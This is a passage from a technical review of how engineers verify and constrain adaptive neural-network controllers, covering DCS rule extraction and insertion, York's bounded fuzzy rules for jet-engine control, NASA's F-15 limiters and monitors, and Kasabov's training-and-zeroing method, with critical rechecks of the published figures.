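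The box only approximates the cell's region. The next rule in the list starts at Mach 0.77404, so neither rule covers Mach 0.7739, although the network produces an output there. Elsarrar notes that boxes can also overlap or extend into another cell's region, though this is less likely with many variables.

Darrah and colleagues measured how closely the extracted rules approximate the network on the Iris data, a standard set of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. They divided the flowers into five groups of 30 and ran five rounds, each time testing the network on a different group after training it on the other four. The rules and the network gave the same classification for 82% of the flowers. This figure does not measure how often either was right, and it does not separate flowers that the rules misclassified from flowers that no rule covered.

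With the flight data, they compared the if-parts of the rules with the input ranges permitted by the project's requirements. They expect the extracted rules to reveal design mistakes such as placing the first two cells at zero, when the Mach number and altitude never reach zero in the permitted range. But the limits of each box are values of recorded inputs, so a box can exceed the permitted range only if an input did. A misplaced centre could distort the regions around it without pushing any box outside that range. Inspecting the centres directly would be a better way to find the mistake.

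The rules are more useful for finding places where the network has learned from unusual inputs. Darrah and colleagues point out that some of the simulated failures might push learning beyond the expected input ranges, and that a rule whose limits fall outside those ranges would show where more simulation is needed. They also suggest comparing the conclusions of neighbouring rules to see whether the derivatives change smoothly from one region to the next.

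### Exact rules and exact checks

According to Elsarrar, a second extraction method produces rules that agree with the network 100% of the time. An exact description is possible because the borders between cells are straight. An input *v* is at least as close to the centre *w*₁ as to *w*₂ when |*v* − *w*₁|² ≤ |*v* − *w*₂|². Multiplying this out removes the squares of *v* and leaves

2(*w*₂ − *w*₁) · *v* ≤ |*w*₂|² − |*w*₁|²

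where the dot means multiplying the two lists value by value and adding the results. One such inequality for each rival cell defines a cell's region exactly.

The exact rules are harder to read. Suppose one cell has its centre at speed 7 (in tenths of the speed of sound) and altitude 6, and another at speed 8 and altitude 4. An input with speed *s* and altitude *a* is nearer to the first centre when *s* − 2*a* ≤ −2.5. An engineer cannot check this condition against a table of permitted speeds and altitudes. With four inputs and a dozen cells, each rule could need up to eleven such conditions, all involving all four inputs. Elsarrar describes the exact rules as difficult for people to understand, although a program can run them in place of the network once its weights are fixed.

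Straight borders also make it easy to check whether a rule holds over its whole region. Wurm proved that this check is hard for networks of ReLU or Heaviside units (a Heaviside unit is either fully on or fully off). It is easier for a DCS that just returns the nearest cell's stored output. To check the rule "inside the box, the output is at most 2", an engineer only needs to determine whether the region of any cell with an output above 2 overlaps the box. Linear inequalities describe both the region and the box, so linear programming, a standard and fast method, can settle each case. This argument follows from the geometry and is not a published result. As with any adaptive network, every later update would require a new check.

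### Turning boxes into cells

A DCS normally starts with two cells in random positions, so a safety engineer has no initial knowledge to examine. Elsarrar starts it with one cell for each rule. The cell's centre lies at the midpoint of each range in the rule's if-part, and the network stores the rule's conclusion with the cell. The rest of the insert-train-extract cycle runs as usual.

The thesis illustrates this with six rules for the Iris data. The table's last column gives the midpoints of the ranges, in the same order as the measurements.

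| Rule | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width | Species | Starting centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7–7.4 | 2.8–3.6 | 5.7–6.1 | 1.6–2.5 | Virginica | 7.05, 3.2, 5.9, 2.05 |
| 2 | 4.3–5.0 | 2.3–3.6 | 1.0–1.6 | 0.1–0.3 | Setosa | 4.65, 2.95, 1.3, 0.2 |
| 3 | 6.3–6.9 | 2.5–3.4 | 5.1–6.0 | 1.8–2.5 | Virginica | 6.6, 2.95, 5.55, 2.15 |
| 4 | 5.0–6.0 | 2.0–2.9 | 3.0–4.0 | 1.0–1.4 | Versicolour | 5.5, 2.45, 3.5, 1.2 |
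| 5 | 5.5–6.1 | 2.6–3.0 | 4.0–4.5 | 1.0–1.5 | Versicolour | 5.8, 2.8, 4.25, 1.25 |
| 6 | 7.3–7.7 | 2.6–3.8 | 6.3–6.9 | 1.8–2.3 | Virginica | 7.5, 3.2, 6.6, 2.05 |

Elsarrar's own list of centres matches only the first four rules. Its last two centres, (6, 2.6, 5.2, 1.7) and (6.75, 3, 4.7, 1.5), are not the midpoints of any of the printed boxes.

Once a rule has become a cell, its limits no longer apply. A flower with a sepal length of 5.1, a sepal width of 3.5, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.2 fits none of the six rules, because its sepal is 0.1 too long for Rule 2. The network still classifies it as Setosa, since the centre from Rule 2 is by far the nearest. This is useful for classifying flowers, but it would be a problem if the rule's limits were meant to restrict where the network may be used.

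The midpoint also doesn't show how wide the box is. Suppose one rule covers values from 0 to 2 and another covers values from 2 to 10. Their midpoints are 1 and 6, so the border between the cells is at 3.5 instead of 2. The network then applies the first rule to every value between 2 and 3.5, where the second rule should apply.

The same thing happens with the rules that Elsarrar inserted for the second experiment, which predicts whether mortality in a county is high, average or low. One rule predicts low mortality if religious adherence is between 62.49 and 192.46, violent crime between 0 and 0.96, occupied housing between 89.9 and 98.3, and the share of uninsured adults between 0 and 10.9. A county with values of 65, 0.9, 90 and 10 satisfies all four conditions, but it is about 63 units from the midpoint of this rule and only 16 from the midpoint of the rule for average mortality. Before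 any training, the network would therefore contradict the expert's rule for this county. The range for religious adherence is so wide that its midpoint is far from most counties near the lower limit.

An engineer could preserve the borders by using more cells. In the first example, centres at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 put a border at exactly 2, and the last four cells store the second rule's conclusion. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each of four variables into five parts would take 625 cells, while the networks in Elsarrar's main tests grew to at most 15. Many small cells would also weaken the protection against overfitting, which is why Elsarrar limits the number of cells.

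### The two accuracy tests

In the Iris experiment, Elsarrar trained the network ten times starting from two random cells and ten times starting from inserted rules. Each run used a random 75% of the flowers for training and the rest for testing, and the network could grow to four cells. With inserted rules, average accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.7% for the network and from 90.2% to 94.2% for the rules extracted from it. The thesis reports improvements of 2.5% and 2.2%, but the differences are 2.3 and 4.0 percentage points. The 2.5% figure is correct as a relative increase, but the 2.2% figure matches neither the absolute nor the relative increase.

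These gains are small. Each test set held about 37 flowers, so the network's gain of 2.3 percentage points is less than one additional correct flower per run. The thesis reports the network's averages as 92.4 ± 1.86 and 94.7 ± 1.57 without explaining the ± figures. Chance alone would make accuracy on random test sets of this size vary by about four points between runs, so the ± figures are probably uncertainties of the ten-run averages. If so, chance could easily explain the network's gain. The evidence that the extracted rules improved is somewhat stronger, because their gain is almost twice its uncertainty.

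The origin of the inserted rules is a more serious weakness. No botanist was available, so Elsarrar used rules similar to those previously extracted from trained networks. These rules may have contained information about the same flowers that appeared in the test sets. In effect, the experiment compared a random start with a start near an earlier solution. *Rule Insertion Technique for Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Network*, a separate paper on the Iris work, concludes that insertion gives better accuracy with the same training. The result supports this for good starting positions, but it does not show that an expert could have supplied them.

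For the second experiment, Elsarrar did work with an expert, Cossman, a researcher who had studied mortality in American counties. The data covered 3,058 counties. Cossman chose twelve variables and divided them into three groups of four: social conditions, socioeconomic status, and access to things such as transport and high-speed internet. The rules came from her knowledge of how each variable relates to mortality. The results are averages of five training runs for each combination of groups.

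| Variables | Network without rules | Network with rules | Extracted rules, without insertion | Extracted rules, with insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.652 | 0.712 | 0.674 | 0.716 |
| Socioeconomic and social | 0.672 | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Socioeconomic and access | 0.636 | 0.708 | 0.640 | 0.710 |
| Social and access | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.492 | 0.564 |
| Socioeconomic | 0.674 | 0.694 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
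| Social | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.678 |
| Access | 0.730 | 0.720 | 0.564 | 0.618 |

Insertion raised the network's accuracy in six of the seven cases, by up to 7.2 percentage points. In the Access group, accuracy fell from 0.730 to 0.720, and Elsarrar suggests dropping some of that group's variables. The thesis doesn't report how much accuracy varied between runs in these cases, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. The larger differences are more convincing than the Iris result, because the rules came from a person's knowledge of the subject and the test sets contained several hundred counties.

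Elsarrar's preliminary runs suggest that other design choices can matter as much as the rules. One network started from random cells, used the original scales and grew to only five cells. It scored 0.727 on the same twelve variables, compared with 0.712 for the later network with inserted rules. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Elsarrar seems to have scored the preliminary runs on nearly all the counties, including those used for training.

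The extracted rules also had large gaps for some groups of variables. In the Access group, the share of counties that both the network and its rules could classify was 31% without insertion and 65% with it. For the social and access variables together, the shares were 8% and 11%. In one preliminary test, the rules scored a perfect 1.000 on the Access variables, but both methods could classify only 0.7% of the counties. An engineer who uses extracted rules to examine a network therefore needs to know how much of the input space the rules cover as well as how accurate they are.

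### Two untested uses

Neither experiment tested whether inserted rules can keep an adaptive network inside a region or make it forget data. Earlier writings on verifying the DCS mainly concerned rule extraction. Taylor's *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* introduced promising techniques for checking neural networks and adaptive systems, from research that followed NASA's interest in the subject. In the abstract of *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation*, Taylor and Darrah (2005) argue that rule extraction should count as a formal method, a class of methods that use logic and mathematics to specify and check software. The abstract of Darrah and Taylor's 2011 chapter, *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System*, describes a possible tool that would translate a trained network into rules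 and could also monitor its state.

Neither abstract proposes inserting rules to confine a network or to make it forget. Elsarrar, supervised by Darrah, wrote in 2019 that nobody had previously investigated a way of inserting rules into a DCS, so an earlier test of either use is unlikely. Elsarrar's own tests measure only accuracy, and the planned further work covers more datasets and other types of network. The arguments below about what would happen are deductions from the update rule, and no experiment has confirmed them.

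### Keeping the cells inside a box

Suppose an engineer inserts cells inside a permitted box and lets the network learn only from inputs in that box. The update can be rewritten as

*w* + *e*(*v* − *w*) = (1 − *e*)*w* + *ev*

If *e* is between 0 and 1, the new centre is a weighted average of the old centre and the input, so for each variable it lies between two values inside the limits. The centre therefore stays in the box after this update and, by the same argument, after every later one. This also applies to neighbouring cells that move by a different fraction, and to new cells if they start inside the box.

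The argument fails if *e* is greater than 1. With *e* = 1.5, an input at speed 0.79 would move a centre from 0.71 to 0.83, outside a box that ends at 0.8. The permitted region also has to be convex, so that a straight line between any two of its points never leaves it. A box is convex, but two separate boxes together are not. If the permitted speeds are 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.9, and *e* = 0.5, an input at 0.82 moves a centre from 0.58 to 0.70, which is outside both ranges even though every input was permitted.

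Even when all the centres stay inside the region, the network produces an output for every input outside it. If the cell with the highest speed has its centre at 0.78, it determines the output at any higher speed, such as 0.81 or 0.95, because no other centre is nearer.

Inserting guard cells outside the box with the conclusion "no output" would not reliably stop this, because the border depends on the centres of both the guard cell and the normal cell, and training can move them. With a guard cell at 0.82 and a normal cell at 0.78, the border is at exactly 0.80. If training moves the normal cell to 0.76, the border falls to 0.79 and the network rejects inputs it should accept. If the normal cell moves to 0.80, the border rises to 0.81 and the network accepts inputs it should reject. Freezing the guard cell does not help, because the normal cell can still move. A separate check on the input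 before it reaches the network would hold the limit exactly.

To limit the outputs, the engineer must also cap the training targets. Suppose the stored outputs move towards their targets by the same kind of weighted average. If every stored output starts at 2 or less and the targets are capped at 2, no cell's output can exceed 2. But the limit can still be broken if the network must also learn larger outputs outside the box. Suppose a cell at speed 0.76 has an output of 2 and a cell at 0.84 has an output of 4.3, with the border between them at 0.80. If new inputs at 0.81 move the outer cell to 0.82, the border moves to 0.79. Inputs between 0.79 and 0.80 now produce 4.3, which breaks the limit even though neither stored output has changed.

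The approach also conflicts with the purpose of the F-15 network's DCS, which was to adapt to failures. Darrah and colleagues expected some failures to cause learning outside the normal input ranges. If damage forces the aircraft to fly at an unusual angle of attack, a network allowed to learn only from ordinary angles would keep applying what it had learned from an undamaged aircraft. An engineer would have to decide which variables should have fixed limits and which the network needs to explore after a failure.

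### Forgetting a cell and forgetting its data

When an engineer deletes a cell to make a DCS forget a rule, the neighbouring cells apply their own conclusions to the inputs that the deleted cell covered. Suppose three cells have centres at 1, 6 and 11, so the middle cell covers the values from 3.5 to 8.5. If the engineer deletes the middle cell, the first cell takes over the values from 3.5 to 6 and the third takes over those from 6 to 8.5. Depending on the task, the neighbouring rules may be reasonable substitutes for an outdated rule, or they may be worse than the rule they replace.

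In the terms used earlier, deleting the cell may achieve unlearning of a behaviour but not untraining, because the data the cell learned from still influences the network. Every input that moved the middle cell also moved the cells connected to it, and those cells keep their new positions. The inputs may also have affected where the network added cells.

The update rule shows how much of an individual input remains in a centre. If a centre starts at *w*₀ and receives *n* inputs, and every update uses the same fraction *e*, its final position is

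(1 − *e*)ⁿ*w*₀ + *e*(1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻¹*v*₁ + … + *e*(1 − *e*)*v*ₙ₋₁ + *e**v*ₙ

An input therefore has a weight of *e* when it arrives and *e*(1 − *e*)ᵏ after *k* further updates. With *e* = 0.1, its weight falls from 10% to 3.5% after ten updates and to just under 1% after 22, but never reaches zero.

The first term applies to an inserted rule, whose midpoint is the starting position *w*₀. With *e* = 0.1, that midpoint contributes less than 10% of the centre's position after 22 updates. Training thus weakens correct rules and faulty data at the same rate. An engineer could protect a rule by setting *e* to zero for its cell, but the cell's region would still change whenever a neighbouring cell moved or the network added a cell nearby.

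This kind of fading depends on how many times a cell is updated, not on how much time passes. If a faulty sensor recorded ten flights at a speed the aircraft rarely reaches, the cell for that speed may never be updated again. It would then keep the faulty data for as long as the network is in use, even if the aircraft flew thousands of hours at other speeds.

The weights also understate an input's influence, because an input can change which cells learn from later inputs. Suppose two cells have centres at 1 and 6, and *e* is 0.5. An input at 3.4 moves the first centre to 2.2 and the border from 3.5 to 4.1. The next input, at 3.9, now updates the first cell instead of the second. Subtracting the earlier input's share from the first centre would not correct this, because the later input would still have moved the first centre and not the second. To unlearn faulty data exactly, the engineer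 would need to keep the original inputs in order, restore the network to its state before the faulty data, and repeat the later training without that data.

The insert-train-extract cycle does not reliably remove the influence of faulty data. The engineer could extract a box from every cell, delete the unwanted rules and start a new network from the midpoints of the remaining boxes, but the limits of those boxes are recorded values and may include the faulty data. If a cell has many inputs between 0 and 2 and one faulty input at 10, its box runs from 0 to 10 and the new centre is at 5 instead of 1. The cycle gives that one input far more influence than ordinary training would, however many correct inputs the cell received. Removing the faulty input before calculating the boxes would return this centre to 1, but would not undo the input's earlier effect on the borders, which determine which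 correct inputs go into each box.

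## Keeping an adaptive controller inside fixed bounds

A rule inserted as a DCS cell loses its limits because the network stores only the middle of the box, which learning can then move. Between 2003 and 2007, Kurd, Kelly and Austin at the University of York designed a network in which learning can adjust each rule, but only within bounds that engineers fix beforehand. On the F-15 programme, NASA's engineers instead put most of the protection outside the network, in monitors that could overrule its commands.

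### What a safe network has to do

When the York work began, industry used neural networks in safety-related systems mainly in advisory roles, because nobody could argue convincingly that a network was safe enough to make the final decision. The international standard IEC 61508 allowed them only at the lowest of its four safety integrity levels.

Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, set out four requirements for a stronger role:

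- The network computes the intended function, or a part of it that is free of hazards.
- Its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable, so that learning never spoils an output that was valid before.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It produces no hazardous output, whatever the input.

An engineer could meet the second requirement by letting the network learn during development but not in service. Kurd and Kelly mention this option, but warn that such restrictions can remove the adaptability that made the network worth using. They also consider good test results insufficient, because tests treat the network as a black box. They propose instead using a network whose parts correspond to readable rules, and analysing those rules.

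### The W lifecycle

Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Safety Lifecycle for Developing Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks*, arranged this work in the shape of a W. At the top is the symbolic level, where people read and change rules. At the bottom is the learning level, where training changes the network. Between them is the translation level, where rule insertion and extraction connect the two. The four strokes of the W amount to two rounds of the insert-train-extract cycle:

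1. Experts write down what they know as rules. Safety analysts look for rules that could lead to a hazard and correct them, and the engineers insert the result into a network.
2. The network trains on data and may add units, which represent new rules. Between rounds of training, the analysts extract the rules and examine them. They can change a rule by hand or choose new training data to correct it.
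3. The analysts take the refined rules and work out how far each could change without causing a hazard.
4. The engineers reinsert the rules together with these limits. The network can now adjust its rules within the limits but cannot add new ones. This restricted learning may continue in service, and engineers can extract the current rules at any time.

Ordinary insertion lacks the third step. KBANN lets training revise every rule except those the user freezes. In the W lifecycle, training may revise any rule during development, when an analyst will examine the result. In service, it can change a rule only within limits the analyst has already approved. An early version of the York network was based on KBANN, and for that version the analysts asked what would happen if learning added, removed or reversed a condition. For the later fuzzy version, they asked how far the numbers in a rule could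 change.

### A fuzzy rule with bounds

The later version is a fuzzy self-organising map, in which each unit represents a fuzzy rule for part of the input space. *Exploiting Safety Constraints in Fuzzy Self-organising Maps for Safety Critical Applications* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2004) derives the constraints on these rules from hazard analysis.

A simplified controller with invented numbers shows how the bounds work. It sets the angle of the inlet guide vanes in a jet engine, which direct air into the compressor, according to the compressor's speed as a percentage of its maximum. Rule A recommends 12° near a speed of 70, and rule B recommends 20° near a speed of 80. Each rule has full strength, 1, at its centre, and its strength falls steadily to zero at a distance of 10. The output is the average of the two angles, weighted by the strengths *m*:

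output = (*m*_A × 12 + *m*_B × 20) / (*m*_A + *m*_B)

At a speed of 75 both strengths are 0.5, so the angle is 16°.

Suppose the analysts allow A's angle to vary between 10° and 14° and B's between 18° and 22°. If an update would take A's angle to 15°, the network blocks it. Because the output is a weighted average, it stays between 10° and 22° wherever at least one of the rules applies. This is true for any sequence of training data, including faulty data.

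The rules' positions need limits too. If A could drift to a speed of 80, the controller might apply 12° where it should apply 20°. Rules could also drift apart and leave a gap. Suppose A's centre can move between 68 and 72, and B's between 78 and 82. If their reach could shrink from 10 to 6, A might end at 74 and B begin at 76, leaving the controller with no output at 75. With a minimum reach of 8, the rules overlap even when their centres are as far apart as possible.

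The overlap prevents a jump in the output but not a steep change. In the worst case, A alone determines the angle up to a speed of 74 and B alone from 76, so the angle could rise from 10° to 22° within two percentage points of speed. If the vanes or the engine cannot tolerate that, the analysts have to require a wider overlap or bring the permitted angles closer together.

### The gas-turbine engine

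The main hazard in the York group's example is engine surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine. It is a particular concern when the pilot demands high thrust. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues describe a "surge line", which marks where surge occurs at each engine speed, and a "working line", which marks how close to the surge line the engine is allowed to operate. The distance between the two lines is the surge margin.

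An engine wears between services, so a controller tuned for a new engine gradually becomes less suitable. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied the bounded network to this problem and reported that it adapted to changes such as engine degradation and cost less than conventional approaches. Their results from a simulated engine show that a bounded network can still learn something useful. The safety claim depends on a separate argument that the hazard analysis found the relevant failures and the bounds prevent them.

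If the analysis is right and the software enforces the bounds correctly, learning cannot push an output outside the permitted range, open a gap between rules or cause a sudden jump. The output may still be wrong but within the bounds, the analysts may have overlooked a hazard, or a processor fault may corrupt the bounds.

Kurd and colleagues later added that engineers cannot practically work out the bounds for a controller with several inputs. With three inputs divided into five ranges each, for example, there could be 125 rules, and the safe output for each would depend on all three inputs. They also noted that an engine has several controllers, for the guide vanes, the fuel flow and the exhaust nozzle, and what is safe for one depends on what the others are doing.

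The third problem is that bounds can become wrong in an emergency. In normal operation, the engine in the example should keep a surge margin of 6.6%. If the aircraft is about to collide with something, a margin of 1% is acceptable because the pilot needs full thrust. Bounds designed for normal flight would limit that thrust. They might also be unsuitable after sudden damage to the turbine blades.

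As a remedy, Kurd and colleagues propose calculating new bounds during the flight with a detailed model of the engine. But this weakens the original argument, which relied on analysts having approved the bounds before the flight. The guarantee would depend on the sensors, the accuracy of the model and the speed of the calculation. Changing the bounds can also make the controller's output jump suddenly if it lies outside the new ones, so they suggest smoothing the transition. They present the framework as a concept that still needs much work.

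### NASA's limiters

The F-15's later adaptive controller ran on a single processor with no backup and added corrections to the commands of a conventional control system. Larson, Burken and colleagues write in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the main worry was a "hardover", a faulty command that rapidly moves a control surface and holds it in its new position. The pilot required that disengaging the network change the aircraft's acceleration by no more than 0.5 g sideways and 2 g perpendicular to the wings.

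The engineers began with a monitor that checked whether the aircraft's state stayed within fixed ranges, such as an angle of attack between −4° and 12°, a Mach number between 0.55 and 0.95, and an altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. If any value left its range, the flight control computers disengaged the network and returned to conventional control.

This was too slow. When the engineers inserted a hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. With a hardover in roll, the monitor never acted, because the sideways acceleration stayed within its limit.

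They therefore added a "floating limiter", which checks the network's command before the aircraft responds to it. The limiter places a window around the command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. The window follows the command, but much more slowly. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, and the limiter then does three things:

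1. It slows the command to the speed of the window.
2. It sends the network a signal to stop learning.
3. It starts a timer, and if the command is still at the edge after 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, it returns the aircraft to conventional control.

With this limiter, the same pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. The engineers also simulated hardovers at half-second intervals throughout a series of manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 tests. They did not fly a test condition if the predicted load exceeded 80% of the airframe's design limit, unless further analysis cleared it. In one simulated case, the load on the forward fuselage stayed well below that level with the limiter but rose above 200% of the design limit without it.

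A limiter tight enough to stop a hardover can also stop a necessary correction. In a few simulations, the limiter disengaged the network mid-manoeuvre or moments after it was switched on, typically when the simulated failure was severe. These disengagements stopped when the engineers replaced the pre-programmed control movements with recordings of a human pilot, who had compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability.

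The engineers also used different settings before a failure, during the three seconds after it, and once it had stabilised. They could do this because they introduced the failures themselves and knew when each began and how large it was. In a real failure, the system would have to detect the failure's onset and size before choosing the right settings.

### Familiar inputs and validated areas

Other guards check whether the network is working with the kind of input it was prepared for. Support vector data description learns a boundary around earlier inputs. In its simplest form, it looks for a sphere with centre *a* and radius *R* that is as small as possible but still contains most of the examples *x*ᵢ. It minimises

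*R*² + *C* Σ ξᵢ

subject to |*x*ᵢ − *a*|² ≤ *R*² + ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is zero for an example inside the sphere and positive for one outside it. The constant *C* sets the price of leaving examples out. At most 1/*C* of them can lie outside, so with *C* = 0.1 the method can leave out up to ten, which keeps a few faulty readings from stretching the boundary. A new input counts as familiar if it falls inside.

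A sphere fits most data poorly, so the method usually measures distance with a kernel, a function that compares two inputs as if it had first mapped them into a space with more dimensions. A sphere in that space can correspond to a curved boundary around the original data. Suppose an aircraft has flown slowly at low altitude and fast at high altitude. A box around those flights would also include fast flight at low altitude, but a curved boundary can exclude it.

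The detector only reports that an input is unfamiliar, and the designer has to decide whether the system should then stop learning, change controllers or just warn the pilot. Stopping learning, like confining the DCS to a box, can keep the controller from adapting to damage.

Kurd and Kelly mention two more designs from a 1999 thesis by Venema. A "gating network" passes an input to a module only if the input lies in the area where engineers have validated that module. A "guarded network" accepts every input, but a monitor checks that its behaviour does not depart too far from what is expected.

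| Protection | What it checks | When | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded fuzzy rule | A proposed change to the rule | At each learning step | The network blocks the change |
| F-15 envelope monitor | The state of the aircraft | Throughout the flight | Conventional control takes over |
| F-15 floating limiter | How far and how fast the command moves | Before the aircraft responds | The limiter slows the command and stops learning, then conventional control takes over |
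| Support vector data description | Whether an input resembles earlier data | When the input arrives | An alarm, with a response chosen by the designer |
| Gating network | Whether an input is in the validated area | Before the module receives it | The module does not receive the input |
| Guarded network | Whether behaviour departs from expectations | While the module is running | A response chosen by the designer |

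### A wrong output within the bounds

Suppose rule A in the engine controller should recommend 12° and may vary between 10° and 14°. A faulty sensor causes learning to raise the angle by 0.01° a minute. After a little over three hours it has reached 13.9°, which is wrong but still within bounds. The bounded network does not correct it, because no update has crossed a limit. If the hazard analysis was right, 13.9° is not dangerous, but the engine may run less efficiently.

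Most of the external guards would miss this drift too. An envelope monitor acts only if the error pushes the engine or aircraft out of its permitted range. A detector of unfamiliar inputs helps only if the faulty sensor's readings look unusual.

The floating limiter is designed to limit rapid changes and lets slow ones through. Before any failure, its pitch window could move by up to 1 degree per second squared every second. A command growing at half that rate would never reach the edge of the window and would take ten minutes to reach the separate fixed limit of 300 degrees per second squared, although the envelope monitor or the pilot would probably react sooner.

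Larson and colleagues recorded mild, slow drift in a piloted evaluation where the controller had no failure to correct. Four of the network's yaw weights kept growing throughout each test, and so did the yaw command. The weights stayed far below 1, disengaging the network caused only minor changes in the yaw rate, and nothing hazardous happened.

A guard can catch slow drift if it compares the network with something that does not learn. An engineer could keep a frozen copy of the approved engine controller and raise an alarm when the adaptive controller differs from it by more than 1.5°. The alarm would sound at 13.5°, after two and a half hours. But if wear had made 13.8° the right angle, the alarm would also sound during correct learning. Tightening rule A's bounds to between 11.5° and 12.5° has the same drawback. Both methods measure only the size of a change, so someone has to examine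 the data that caused it to tell whether it is wrong or useful. The W lifecycle makes this easier because engineers can extract the current rule and see that its angle has moved from 12° to 13.9°.

### Inside or outside the network

Bounds inside the network cover every state that learning can reach. If analysts have shown that every permitted setting is safe, nobody needs to recheck the network after each update. The bounds also act before a hazardous output occurs, whereas the F-15's envelope monitor acted only once the aircraft was in trouble. The controller can keep operating when it reaches a bound, which matters if there is no good replacement. NASA's monitors relied on conventional control to take over, although a failure may have made that control less effective.

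Guards outside the network have the advantage that they are simple and do not change. Engineers can verify the floating limiter by checking a few comparisons and testing them with bad commands, without understanding what the network has learned. The limiter also ran in the flight control computers, separately from the network's processor, so it could stop a bad command caused by a hardware or software fault that could also disable bounds stored with the network.

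The two designs are compatible, and the F-15 controller also had some internal limits. Larson and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that its weights remain bounded, and the engineers could set upper and lower limits on them. But limits on weights restrict the output much less directly than limits on a fuzzy rule. If a command is the sum of ten inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and every input and weight lies between −1 and 1, the command can still be anywhere between −10 and 10. In the York network, the analysts set limits on the recommended angle itself, so they could compare those limits directly with what the engine can tolerate.

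## Fuzzy rule networks that discard old knowledge

The York bounds keep an approved rule in force as long as the controller runs. Other rules go out of date, and an adaptive network may need to drop them to make room for new ones. Kasabov, at the University of Otago in New Zealand, looked for ways to discard old knowledge without losing everything a network had learned. In 1996 he tried setting the weak weights of a trained network to zero before training it on new data. Later he designed networks that add, merge and delete whole rules while they run.

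### Fuzzy rules as layers of a network

A fuzzy rule uses labels, as in "if the speed is medium and the altitude is low, the correction is small". Each label has a membership function, which gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a value fits the label. Suppose membership in "low", "medium" and "high" reaches 1 at speeds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, and falls linearly to zero at the neighboring peaks. A speed of 0.75 is then medium to a degree of 0.75 and high to a degree of 0.25.

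Kasabov, Kim and colleagues, in *FuNN*, describe a network with five layers that follow the parts of such a rule:

1. The input layer receives the numbers, such as speed and altitude.
2. The condition layer has a unit for each label and calculates the degrees of membership.
3. The rule layer has a unit for each rule. The weights leading into it represent the importance of each condition.
4. The action layer has a unit for each output label. The weights leading into it represent confidence in each rule's conclusion.
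5. The output layer averages the peaks of the output labels, weighted by the activity of their units, and returns one number.

An engineer inserts a rule by setting the weights on either side of a rule unit, and backpropagation then adjusts them. Training may also move the peaks of the labels, but only within a band set for each peak. If an update pushes a peak past the edge of its band, the algorithm puts it back at the edge, so "medium" stays between "low" and "high". Unlike the York bounds, these bands protect only the meaning of the labels, so training can still change a rule's conclusion from "small" to "large".

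When new data arrive, an engineer can train the network on the new data alone, which Kasabov and colleagues call the aggressive strategy, or on the old and new data together, which they call the conservative strategy. They report that mixing some of the old data with the new tends to be most efficient, but an adaptive system may no longer have its old data. The zeroing experiments used the aggressive strategy.

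### Training and zeroing

Kasabov calls his 1996 procedure the method of training and zeroing:

1. Start the network with random weights or with inserted rules.
2. Train it on the first set of data.
3. Extract rules by keeping only the weights above a chosen threshold.
4. Set all the weaker weights in the network to zero. If the rules may contain "not", compare absolute values, so that strong negative weights survive.
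5. Train the network on the next set of data and repeat from step 3.

He expects the weak weights to hold mostly noise and fine detail, and the strong ones to hold the general rules. The threshold determines how coarse the surviving rules are. He also compares zeroing weights to what happens in the brain, where very small synapses die out if nothing has updated them for some time. But his method checks only the size of a weight, not how long ago it last changed, so it may delete the newest pattern in the data and keep the oldest. This makes it poorly suited to his own example of a share-price network that should forget prices from two years ago.

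Weak weights can also matter in combination. Suppose a rule unit has one incoming weight of 2 and ten of 0.3, all from fully active units. The ten weak links together contribute 3, more than the strong one, but zeroing weights weaker than 0.7 removes them all. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method also drops weak links, but it then retrains the units' thresholds to compensate. After zeroing, Kasabov's method trains only on the new data, so it cannot restore knowledge that was only in the old data.

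### The unemployment experiment

Kasabov defined two coefficients to measure the effect:

- Adaptation is the error on the new data before training on it, divided by the error on the new data afterwards. A higher value means a larger improvement.
- Forgetting is the error on the old data after the new training, divided by the error on the old data before it. A value of 1 means no loss.

He tested both on the unemployment series mentioned earlier. The task was to predict the next quarter's unemployment from inputs such as government spending, exports and recent unemployment. He divided the data into three sets, A, B and C, and trained an ordinary network for 10,000 passes on each in turn. For comparison, he trained a fuzzy network on A, zeroed it at a threshold of 0.7, then trained it on B and C. The table gives the errors on each set at each stage.

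| Stage | Ordinary: A | Ordinary: B | Ordinary: C | Zeroed: A | Zeroed: B | Zeroed: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A, and zeroing in the second network | 0.013 | 0.08 | – | 0.22 | 0.55 | – |
| After 500 passes on B | – | – | – | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| After all training on B | 0.055 | 0.0055 | 0.038 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.12 |
| After training on C | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

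Kasabov reports an adaptation of 16 and a forgetting of 4.2 for the ordinary network, compared with 22 and 0.98 for the zeroed one after 500 passes on B. He concludes that zeroed networks adapt better and forget less. Recalculating from the printed errors gives 14.5 instead of 16 and 0.91 instead of 0.98, possibly because of rounding.

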